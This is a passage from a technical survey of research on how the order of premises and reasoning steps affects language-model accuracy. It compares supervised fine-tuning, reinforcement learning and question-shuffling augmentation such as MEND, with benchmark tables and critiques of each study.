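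Reinforcement learning sampled eight chains per question. When Hou and colleagues trained SFT on as many correct chains for each question as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000 in all, its average on the other tasks came close to that of reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 chains with wrong answers brought SFT level with reinforcement learning. Training on a mixture of chains, 90% from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, gave better results than reinforcement learning. More chains also mean more training, but the researchers report that a separate experiment ruled out the extra computation as the explanation for the improvement.

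They attribute the gain partly to rare solution methods. Another language model identified 138 different methods in the chains. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used them more often in the tests. This is evidence that variety in methods helps, but not that variety in step order does, because starting the apples problem with Cem instead of Ben doesn't change the method.

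Answer format may also explain some of the original difference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training and 1.1% after SFT on single chains from Qwen3-14B. Guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read the format of many answers.

Hou and colleagues also analysed a one-layer transformer for which each question has *K* correct answers. They proved that reinforcement learning gives all *K* nearly equal probability, while SFT is reliable in new situations only for answers that make up at least 1/log *K* of its training data. If the answers stood for step orders, this result would favour reinforcement learning. But the network in the proof starts with no bias towards any of the answers. A pretrained model that already tends to start with Ben could keep doing so and still earn full reward.

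Other comparisons still favour reinforcement learning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained the same models on the same abductive reasoning tasks (finding the best explanation for some facts), using either fixed chains or rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning did better on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods used the same training tasks, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the advantage. However, the advantage could come from not imitating given chains or from training on more varied reasoning, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

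Jiang and Zhai also trained models on their questions about relations such as "in front of". SFT reached 100% on the relations used in training but transferred little to others. On 12 unfamiliar relations, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which a model answered a question and an equivalent version of it the same way from 60.0% to 83.5%. It also did better than SFT on those relations, but Jiang and Zhai caution that the two methods used different data and amounts of training. Some of their equivalent questions change both the wording and the premise order, so the rate of matching answers cannot isolate the effect of order.

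Too little training can also make SFT look rigid. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long chains of reasoning. After one pass through the data, its scores in other areas had improved little or fallen. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9%, while one pass through all 20,000 gave 46.8%. Repetition helped more than variety here, though even the smaller dataset contained thousands of different problems.

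### Pairing problem templates with solution steps

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether memorization is a problem depends on what the training data lead a model to memorize. On its account, ordinary SFT teaches a model which solution steps go with which problem templates, but not when a step is valid. A canonical step order could be part of such an association, as in "for this kind of question, start with Ben".

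They describe two common errors. A model may apply a theorem without checking its conditions, or attach the conclusion to the wrong object. In one test, they asked models whether Pythagoras's theorem applied to a triangle with a given angle. Models were more likely to say yes when the question included the words "right angle", even when the angle wasn't 90 degrees. Untuned models already relied too much on keywords, so SFT can't be the only cause.

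The proposed remedy, Theorem-SFT, replaces worked solutions with descriptions of theorems from the same training sets. Each description gives the theorem's conditions, counterexamples, and the roles that objects in a problem can play. Other examples combine two to five theorems and show how each conclusion meets the conditions of the next theorem. This is close to teaching the dependency rule, because the model learns to check that a step's inputs are available.

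On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Theorem-SFT did better than ordinary SFT on all three language models:

| Model | Untuned | Ordinary SFT | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

The largest gain was on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 49.5% to 69.7% when training updated only its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Updating all the model's layers gave 66.9%, and ordinary SFT lowered the score to 38.8%. The 3-billion-parameter version gained about six points from updating only the MLP layers, but nothing from updating the whole model.

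Theorem-SFT gave these models better training data, but the results don't establish why it was better. Theorem-SFT changed the style and content of the text as well as its structure. Ordinary SFT also often left models worse than before, which poor solutions can do even without fixed templates. Ren and colleagues found that low-quality solutions lowered Qwen3-14B's score on the same benchmark from 77.8% to 74.8%, while long, checked chains raised it to 95.1%.

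Correct answers also don't prove that a model checks its steps. One solution that Peng and colleagues present as a success expands (2*x* − 10)³ incorrectly, with 400*x* instead of 600*x*. It then gives factors that don't match its own equation but happen to yield the right roots. Peng and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning or test the models on reordered problems.

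### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is a related failure with single facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a fine-tuned model was given only the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

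The training method affects how well a model does on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one such task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the reversal curse by training on text in both directions while keeping names intact.

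In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) compared this kind of augmentation with training a model to reason. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about two separate sets of invented categories. The task was like learning that dogs are mammals and then having to list dogs among the mammals. In the hardest cases, called strict reversals, the model could not reach the answer by combining other facts.

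For the augmented version, a model read the whole first set and wrote further inferences, which the researchers added to the training data. For the reasoning version, they fine-tuned the model on a few example reasoning chains and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers about the first set. They also trained the augmented model with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference.

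On the first set, augmentation improved strict reversals. Chaudhry and colleagues think this was mainly because the added data contained the test questions. On the second set, where neither method had received extra training, augmentation was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning model kept its advantage, but on strict reversals it still did much worse than a model that had all the facts in its prompt.

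The second test shows that the benefit didn't extend to facts without added inferences. Because it removed the augmentation along with the leak, it cannot show how much of the original gain came from leakage.

The reasoning model didn't really learn to reverse facts either. Given a description of one of the celebrities, it generated names, recalled what it had learned about each and looked for a match. Each check used the fact in its original direction. This worked sometimes, but the model often misjudged matches or never generated the right name.

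The reversal curse differs from premise-order effects in two ways that limit the comparison. First, a reordered word problem states all the facts in the question, and Chaudhry and colleagues' model handled reversals best under that condition. Second, leakage is easier to avoid when testing premise order. Adding the reverse of a fact to the training data gives away the answer to a test of that reversal, but shuffling the premises of a training question does not give away the answer to a new question with different names and numbers.

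## Tests of released models on shuffled questions and shuffled chains

Much of the evidence on order comes from tests of released models that the experimenters did not train. The experimenters reorder the parts of a question or the steps of a finished reasoning chain, then count how many answers are still right. They can test very large models this way, but they don't know which orders those models saw in training.

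### Logic problems in five orders

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested four models on logic problems generated by a program. Each problem listed facts ("Alice is feg") and rules ("If feg and tess, then rabe") using invented words, and the model had to prove a conclusion. The proofs needed 4 to 12 rules, the problems included 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules, and the rules appeared in one of five orders. The set had 200 problems for each combination, or 27,000 in total. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid.

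The orders ranged from the order of the proof, with a Kendall tau (the agreement between two orders) of 1, to the exact reverse, with a tau of −1. These are the scores on problems with 12 rules and no irrelevant ones:

| Tau | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
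| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in proof order, but they reacted differently to the other orders. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved further from proof order, while GPT-4-turbo did worst at 0.5, the mildest change. Chen and colleagues point out that the reversed order suits backward chaining, in which a solver starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that would establish it. This may be why full reversal hurt GPT-4-turbo no more than the mildest change did. Each score is based on 200 problems, so some of the differences among GPT-4-turbo's four lower scores could be due to chance, but its drops of 12 to 20 points from proof order are too large for that. Irrelevant rules increased the effect of order on both GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L.

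The most common error was inventing a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use the rules in the order listed. If the next rule needs a fact that the model hasn't yet proved, the model may assert that fact and carry on. The list rule predicts this error. For PaLM 2-L, the share of answers with invented facts rose from 8.5% with the rules in proof order to 30.0% with them in reverse order.

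The explanation fits the other models less well. GPT-3.5-turbo invented facts in about a third of its answers in every order except the full reverse, where the share was 47.0%. After a partial shuffle, the largest increase was in wrongly answering that the conclusion couldn't be proved, from 24.5% of answers to between 50% and 55%. That looks more like a failure to find the next rule than like blindly applying the rules in the order listed. Gemini 1.0 Pro invented facts in half of its answers even when the rules were in proof order.

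GPT-4-turbo can't have relied on always taking the next rule in the list either. When the rules are in reverse order, each one comes before the rules whose results it needs, so a model using that strategy would fail on every problem. GPT-4-turbo still proved 84% of them, so it evidently usually, but not always, followed the dependencies between rules.

### Word problems selected for failure

To make R-GSM, Chen and colleagues reordered the sentences in GSM8K problems but kept each problem's last sentence in place. More than 60% of the problems have only five sentences, and none has more than eight. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original problems to 85.0% on the reordered ones. PaLM 2-L's fell from 86.4% to 79.5%, Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 80.5% to 69.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%.

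In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, ending up with 240 of them. The reordered version mentions the loss last, in the sentence "He lost 10 bills while getting home." The words "while getting home" still show when he lost them, so the answer is the same. All four models solved the original and failed on the reordered version. In the answer Chen and colleagues print, the model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290.

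The drop on R-GSM is larger than it would be for random orders because of how the orders were chosen. To help with the rewriting, a program searched the possible orders of a problem until it found one that made a model fail. That order could be used in the rewritten version if it preserved the answer. A problem with five sentences, the last of them fixed, has 23 alternative orders. If a model had a 5% chance of failing on any version of the problem, whatever the order, and its failures were independent, a search through all 23 would find a failure about 69% of the time, and that failure would be counted as an effect of order. R-GSM is therefore a guide to the effect of a badly chosen order rather than a typical one.

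Some of the drop may also come from the models' familiarity with the original wording. GSM8K is public, so its problems could have been in their training data, while the reordered versions were new. This is not a concern for the logic problems, because a program generated all five orders.

The published percentages imply that, after reordering, Gemini 1.0 Pro missed about 45 problems it had previously solved and solved about 20 it had previously missed. For GPT-4-turbo, the counts were about 21 and one. Some of the new correct answers may have come from orders that were easier to follow. But any rewriting can change a weak model's answer, so some of Gemini's new errors may have little to do with order.

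### Larger lists and newer models

None of those four models is current, and Jiang and Zhai found much less sensitivity to premise order in newer ones. Their questions about people standing in a line had between 4 and 1,024 people. The models answered yes or no without written steps, and GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting. Their separate tests of order and wording gave these scores:

| Change to the question | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
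|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt sent again) | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 25% of premises reworded | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| 50% reworded | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| 75% reworded | 90.5% | 86.1% |
| All reworded | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 82.9% |

Putting every premise in its converse form hurt performance far more than reshuffling the premises did, and reshuffling the reworded premises hurt it no further. Reshuffling did change a few individual answers. GPT-4.1's answers agreed 96.4% of the time when the experimenters sent the same prompt twice, and 92.6% of the time when they reshuffled the premises. For GPT-5, the figures were 93.7% and 91.1%.

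This doesn't show that newer models would cope equally well with the problems Chen and colleagues used. It compares one random order with another, and the questions allow a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Each question asks about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of those people appears in only one premise. If the only premise about Heather is "Heather is in front of Charles", she must be at the front, whatever the other premises say. A model that uses this shortcut has no chain of dependencies to follow, so the order of the premises should hardly affect it. The shortcut could also explain why wording mattered more, since the answer would then depend on reading the direction of a single sentence correctly.

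Rewording didn't always lower accuracy. When the questions used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 scored 70.9% on the original versions and 83.8% on versions with reworded and reshuffled premises. GPT-5's score rose from 80.4% to 90.0%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, but "yes" was correct for only half, so the new wording may have helped by weakening that bias.

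Written reasoning at high effort raised GPT-5.4's score on the original questions from 77.1% to 99.9%, and the model scored 99.4% on the reworded and reshuffled versions. On a separate set with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the originals with high effort but only 65.0% on the altered versions. Jiang and Zhai used a different mix of rewordings for that set, so the length of the list can't be the whole explanation. They also changed wording and order together.

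Qwen3.5-27B instead lost accuracy mainly because it often ran out of tokens. When it could reason for up to 24,000 tokens, almost all the answers it finished were right, on both the original and altered questions. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered its accuracy to 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the altered versions. Altering the questions mainly seems to have made it reason for longer.

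### Word order within sentences

*Lost in Reordering* (2026) reports larger losses from shuffling parts of each sentence while keeping the sentences, and therefore the premises, in order. It uses the 1,319 GSM8K test questions in Hindi and Malayalam. In both languages the verb usually comes last in writing, but speakers can move parts of a sentence around. Gemini 2.5 Pro first divided each sentence into groups of words that belong together, such as a noun and its adjective. A program then rearranged the groups without moving them past punctuation or certain conjunctions.

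All six open models did worse on the rearranged questions with all four prompting methods. When the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84.0% to 73.6% in Hindi and from 84.5% to 75.0% in Malayalam. Gemma-2-9B lost between 14 and 15 points in each language. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4% in Hindi. With one worked example in the prompt, it lost only 8 points, partly because it also scored much lower on the original questions.

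Many of the errors came from attaching a quantity to the wrong person or thing. In these cases the model misreads a sentence, which can happen before it has to choose a step. In the apples problem, an example would be reading "Ben has 2 more than Ana" as a statement about Ana's total.

It is also unclear how well the rearranged questions kept their meaning. The researchers compared them with the originals using several programs that measure similarity in meaning. In Hindi, the rearranged questions scored about 98%, while fully random scrambles of the words scored between 87% and 93%. In Malayalam, one program's scores were nearly the same for the careful rearrangements (89.4%) and the random scrambles (88.8%). Another language model also checked the questions, but some of the loss in Malayalam may still have occurred because the rearranged sentences were hard to understand.

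### Shuffled chains handed back to large models

Other experiments keep the question unchanged and shuffle the solution. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) had three large open models write reasoning chains for competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming problems (CodeElo) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The experimenters shuffled the lines or words of each chain and gave it back to the same model. They began the model's answer with a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", so that it had to answer immediately instead of solving the problem again.

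| Benchmark | Model | Original chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 62.2% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| CodeElo | OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9% | 46.3% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
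| CodeElo | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1% | 55.6% | 48.0% | 35.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 71.2% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

The abstract's figure for the loss from shuffling lines, less than 0.5 points, holds only for mathematics. On the programming problems, the models lost between 2.5 and 9.6 points. If the chain contains a draft program, shuffling breaks up lines whose order matters, whereas a numerical answer can fit on a single line.

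A long chain also tends to repeat its answer. In one chain that the paper prints, for a problem about number bases, seven lines give the answer, 70. The model therefore has several chances to find the answer, wherever those lines end up after a shuffle.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B still scored 73.3% on AIME when the experimenters masked every occurrence of the correct answer, and 71.3% when they also shuffled the lines. The model must often have worked out the answer from the numbers that remained. Order mattered more when the experimenters masked all the letters as well as the answer. Shuffling the lines then lowered the score from 68.1% to 51.8%.

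The experimenters also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy stayed at 91.3% on unshuffled chains but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% on shuffled ones. Evidently the model didn't just output the most frequent candidate. But the false answer was always 123 and was unrelated to the rest of the chain, which may have made it easy to ignore.

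### Small models that copy the last number

Small models can tolerate shuffled steps for a less impressive reason. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, took GSM8K problems that three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters could solve. He gave each model a worked solution with some of the numbers changed, followed by the marker that introduces a final answer in GSM8K, and let it write only the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers, measured on slightly different subsets of the problems:

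| Solution given to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Only the final answer correct | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Only the final answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the final answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The numbers in the earlier steps made almost no difference as long as the solution contained the final answer. When that answer was wrong, correct working didn't help either. Yet Qwen could finish 39.9% of the problems by itself when the solution stopped just short of the answer, usually with a single calculation. It seems to have ignored working that it could have used because there was a number to copy. (Gemma's low scores, even with correct solutions, arose because the format suited it badly, so its results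 are harder to interpret.)

Copying also explains most of the harm from shuffling. The order of the other steps hardly mattered. When Liu shuffled them but kept the answer step at the end, Qwen scored 99.2% and Llama 96.3%. Their scores fell to 68.5% and 76.7% with the answer step three-quarters of the way through, and to 61.4% and 66.7% with it at the front.

Qwen and Llama copied a wrong number in the last position more often when a sentence presented it as the answer. When Liu added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 41" after the correct answer, they copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. When he added only the number, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. Gemma copied wrong answers only 12% to 19% of the time, on the problems where the format worked.

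Liu also argues that the models copy when they write their own solutions, because 96% to 97% of their answers matched the last number in the solution, and the rate was almost as high for wrong answers. This evidence is weaker, because a model that did the calculation but made a mistake would also write its wrong result at the end and then repeat it.

Formatting also caused many of the errors. Qwen usually wrote its solutions as numbered lists. When Liu shuffled the steps, in four-fifths of Qwen's errors it continued the list instead of giving an answer. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy could mistake these for reasoning errors.

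Larger models copied wrong final numbers much less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of number. This fits the finding that false answers barely affected GPT-OSS-120B.

Shuffling the steps sharply lowered the small models' accuracy on tasks without a number to copy. On a logical deduction task with three options, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 39.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. On a task that required tracking objects as people swapped them, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 58.5%. The second result is less surprising, because the order of the swaps determines who ends up with what.

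### Reading a solution and producing one

Suppose a model receives the original apples question and this shuffled chain: "Dia has 8 + 12 = 20. Ana has 6. Cem has 2 × 6 = 12. Ben has 6 + 2 = 8." The chain already contains every calculation, and the model can read all of it before it writes anything, so it only has to find the line about Dia to answer.

If the question is shuffled instead, the model has to choose and calculate every step itself, and an error in one step carries over into the next. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other because they depend on different probabilities. In the notation used for the training loss, answering from a shuffled chain depends on P(answer | question, shuffled chain), while solving a shuffled question depends on P(*sᵢ* | shuffled question, *s₁ … sᵢ₋₁*) for every step *i*.

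Writing a chain with the final step first can be much harder for a model than reading one in that order. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the final step first, it solved almost none of their problems.

The scores also measure different things. When a model reads its own chain, its accuracy depends largely on whether the chain was correct before it was shuffled. OLMo's 78.0% on shuffled AIME chains mostly reflects the problems it had already solved when it wrote the chains in normal order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* suggests that models might one day generate steps in parallel, since they can read them in any order, but it acknowledges that it tested only answer extraction.

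### The problem of unknown training data

Neither kind of test can show that fine-tuning caused an effect of order, because the training data are unknown and there is usually no comparison model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models they tested preferred proof order either because the models generate text from left to right or because of a bias in the training corpus, but their results can't show which explanation is right. Even if the cause is a bias in the corpus, it could come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

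A gap can also appear in a model that probably never trained on the canonical form. In the flawed early version of their test, Jiang and Zhai listed the names in the order the people stood. The released Qwen3.5-27B, which they had not fine-tuned, scored 90.5% on those questions and 77.3% when the names were shuffled. It apparently used the order of the names as a cue. An observer who didn't know the model's history could easily have taken the 13-point gap as a sign of overfitting.

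Two projects compared a released model with its base version, from before instruction tuning. On AIME, the base and tuned versions of OLMo scored 78.7% and 78.0% when they read chains with shuffled lines, almost the same as each scored on intact ones. On the programming problems, shuffling lowered the base version's score by 15.3 points and the tuned version's by 9.6, so tuning hadn't made the model more dependent on the order of the lines. Liu found that copying was already strong in base models, though in Gemma the presence of the correct answer raised accuracy by 34 points before instruction tuning and 54 points after it. Both projects tested how models read a finished chain, so they don't show whether the same tuning made the models more rigid when solving a shuffled question themselves.

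## Trials of augmenting the question

Experiments with query augmentation train one copy of a model on the original questions and another on those questions plus reordered or reworded versions. The two copies differ only in their training questions, which allows a comparison that tests of released models lack.

### Making a new version of a question

For the apples problem, the procedure has five steps:

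1. Find the premises that can move. All four sentences can, because each makes sense by itself. If the third sentence were "He has twice as many as Ana", it would have to stay put, because "he" would refer to someone in an earlier sentence.
2. Put the premises in a new order, such as Dia, Ana, Ben, Cem, or reword one of them, so that "Ben has 2 more than Ana" becomes "Ana has 2 fewer than Ben".
3. Keep the answer, 20, and the reasoning chain if there is one.
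4. Correct any premise numbers in the chain. If it says "By premise 4, Dia has 8 + 12 = 20", it now has to cite premise 1.
5. Check that the new question still means the same thing.

In an example from He and colleagues, a model solved a problem about an orchestra with the premises in their original order but failed after they were shuffled. Its answer included the false statement that no premise covered which orchestras had premiered pieces of music. It also cited premise 3 for a statement that had been third in the original list but was now second. Training chains would contain the same kind of numbering error if their premise numbers weren't corrected after a shuffle.

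The last step is the hardest to automate. Yao and colleagues give a popcorn problem in which 20 kernels pop in the first 30 seconds, then 60, 80 and 40 in the next three periods. After the pan leaves the heat, a quarter as many pop as in the last period, for a total of 210. The reordered version moves the mention of the pan leaving the heat to just after the second period, and refers to the kernels that popped in "the past 30 seconds of cooking". DeepSeek-V3 took a quarter of 60 instead of 40 and answered 215. The paper presents this as a failure of the model, but a careful person could read the new sentence the same way.

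Program-generated problems avoid this difficulty if every sentence describes a fixed relationship. Both main trials of premise shuffling rely on sentences that can appear in any order.

### The argument for MEND

Yao and colleagues call their method MEND, for "symmetry-enhanced" data augmentation. In their terms, two questions are symmetric if they have the same meaning, which consists of the dependency graph and its starting values. They want a model to be about equally likely to solve both. To explain why models fall short of this, they divide the probability of a right answer into two parts:

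P(*y* | *q*) = ∫ P(*z* | *q*) · Πₜ P(*yₜ* | *y₁ … yₜ₋₁*, *z*, *q*) d*z*

Here *z* is the information the model extracts from the question, such as the four facts about the apples. The first part is the probability of extracting that information, and the second is the probability of writing the right solution from it. The integral sums over everything the model might extract. They argue that models fail on reordered questions mainly in the first part, so training should vary the questions. Adding more reasoning chains mostly trains the second part.

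The formula doesn't establish this, because any probability can be divided this way. The second part still depends on *q*, so premise order can affect the choice of steps even when the model has extracted every fact. A model that follows the list rule could extract all four facts about the apples and still start with Dia because her sentence comes first.

To get some direct evidence, they also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's attention weights which premises mattered to the answer. On logic problems, the classifier worked much better for models trained with MEND than for models with ordinary fine-tuning, while adding chains brought no significant improvement. This suggests that MEND makes it easier to separate relevant premises from irrelevant ones. It provides little evidence about order, since a model can identify the relevant premises without identifying which to use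 first.

A program makes each new version of a question by splitting it into lines, shuffling them, adding lines about unconnected variables and shuffling again. For the apples problem, an added line might be "Eli has 3 fewer apples than Fay." The response stays the same. MEND therefore changes both the order of the lines and the amount of irrelevant information, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Yao and colleagues left rewording the questions for future research.

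### What MEND was tested on

The main problems come from a generator called PromptBench. Each problem lists the values of some variables with invented names and explains how to calculate others from them, as in "aan gets its value by multiplying together the value of aaj and aak." The arithmetic problems start from whole numbers between 0 and 10 and use addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring. The logic problems use true and false values with "and", "or" and "not". In both, the calculations form a tree that leads to a single answer, and each calculation uses at most two earlier values.

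In the arithmetic example that the paper prints, the relevant premises appear in exactly the order in which the chain uses them, with three irrelevant premises mixed in. A model could solve it by skipping the irrelevant lines and otherwise working from top to bottom. (The example also contains the step 7 − 1 = −6, which gives the final answer the wrong sign. If the generator made the same mistake elsewhere, the models learned from some wrong answers, but so did the models in the comparison groups.)

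The most informative comparison is with RC-Aug, a form of chain augmentation that keeps the questions unchanged and adds chains in other valid step orders. For the apples problem, it would add a chain that calculates Cem's number before Ben's.

These are the percentages of arithmetic problems solved, with 200 test problems behind each score. The models trained on problems of two and three steps, so four-step problems were new to all of them:

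| Model | Training | 3 steps: solving order | 3 steps: random | 3 steps: reverse | 4 steps: solving order | 4 steps: random | 4 steps: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original questions | 79.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RC-Aug | 87.0 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MEND | 88.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Original questions | 75.5 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
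| Llama-3.2-1B | RC-Aug | 84.5 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MEND | 81.0 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

On three-step problems, MEND almost eliminated the effect of premise order in both models. RC-Aug improved accuracy in solving order by 7.5 to 9 points but barely improved it on shuffled questions. Averaged over one to four steps, the larger model with RC-Aug scored 79.6% in solving order, 44.1% in random order and 32.9% in reverse. The reverse score was about 5 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

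This is roughly what the two-rules argument predicts, since no question in the RC-Aug training set opens with a sentence that depends on later ones.

RC-Aug also helps to rule out the amount of training as an explanation, because it too adds training examples but leaves the gap between orders as large as before. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, Yao and colleagues increased both augmented datasets from the original size to five times that size, averaging results over three random seeds. RC-Aug's accuracy rose quickly on familiar forms but much more slowly on unfamiliar ones. They report that MEND did better on unfamiliar forms throughout.

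However, random and reverse orders are out-of-distribution for a model trained only in solving order, while a new shuffled question is in-distribution for MEND because its training data contain shuffled questions. The three-step results show that the training data caused most of the gap and that shuffling removes it, but not that shuffling prepares a model for other kinds of change.

The models had to learn something more general than a list of particular orders, because a few shuffled copies per question cover almost none of the possible orders. The printed arithmetic example has 14 relevant premises, which can appear in about 87 billion orders.

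### Longer problems and irrelevant premises

Four-step problems are out-of-distribution for every method, and MEND affected the two models differently on them. It raised the larger model's accuracy on problems in solving order from 32.0% to 37.5%, but halved the smaller model's, from 23.0% to 11.5%. With 200 problems, the larger model's gain could easily be chance, while the smaller model's loss is less likely to be. The smaller model did slightly better on shuffled four-step problems after MEND, but it still failed on more than 90% of them.

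The smaller model may have had to use some of its limited capacity to find premises, or searching a shuffled list may be harder to extend to longer lists than reading from top to bottom. A model that follows the list rule can continue down a longer list without learning anything new. If either explanation is right, training on varied premise orders might make small models worse at longer problems in the canonical order. One pair of runs isn't enough to establish this.

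The other out-of-distribution test used irrelevant premises, with up to four in each training question and up to 40 in each test question. Yao and colleagues mostly graph the accuracy scores, but they also report variances for the larger model's arithmetic scores. As the number of irrelevant premises changed, the standard deviation (the square root of the reported variance) was about 31 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 39 with RC-Aug and 1.5 with MEND. Across premise orders, it was about 14, 27 and 3 points, respectively.

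A small variance doesn't guarantee good results, because a model that always fails has no variance. RC-Aug's variance is larger partly because it scores better in the easy conditions. But the graphs show MEND ahead of the other methods in nearly all of these conditions, so its low variance reflects steady, relatively high accuracy.

Comparing MEND with MEND-RC comes close to testing whether varying the questions helps more than varying the chains. MEND-RC transforms the training questions in the same way as MEND but adds several chains instead of several versions of each question. Its arithmetic scores varied by about 6 points across orders, twice as much as MEND's, and its accuracy was lower. A single shuffled version of each question therefore seems to remove much of the sensitivity to order, and adding more versions seems to help more than adding more chains.

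For the logic problems, a table in the paper shows how often a model's answers matched its most common answer to the same question, whether or not that answer was correct. With 40 irrelevant premises in random order, the rates for Llama-3.2-1B were 71.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 81.6% with RC-Aug and 98.8% with MEND. The table may contain a labelling error, because with no irrelevant premises, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 97.2% in random order but only 76.7% in the solving order used in training.

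### Shuffling at test time

A model can also benefit from varied questions without further training. A method called SCoP rewrites each test question several times, has the model solve every version and takes the most common answer. Yao and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models had lost some of their ability to paraphrase, so they shuffled the sentences instead.

With eight shuffled versions of each question, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on questions in random order rose from 43.8% to 62.6%. This works because wrong chains can lead to many different answers, while correct chains all reach the same one. But accuracy on questions in solving order fell from 77.6% to 64.6%, since shuffling turned easy questions into hard ones. The model must also solve every question eight times, whereas MEND requires extra work only in training.

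### Premise shuffling on existing logic datasets

He and colleagues tried a simpler form of query augmentation on three existing logic datasets. They took about 1,000 training problems from each of FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI and added one copy of every problem with its premises in random order. They then trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B for four epochs on one dataset at a time, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation.

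In these trials, the models learned to give only a label, such as "true" or "uncertain", without a reasoning chain. The steps of reasoning chains were shuffled in separate experiments. The test sets contained 203 new problems for FOLIO and 2,000 for each of the other datasets, along with shuffled versions.

These are the averages over the three datasets:

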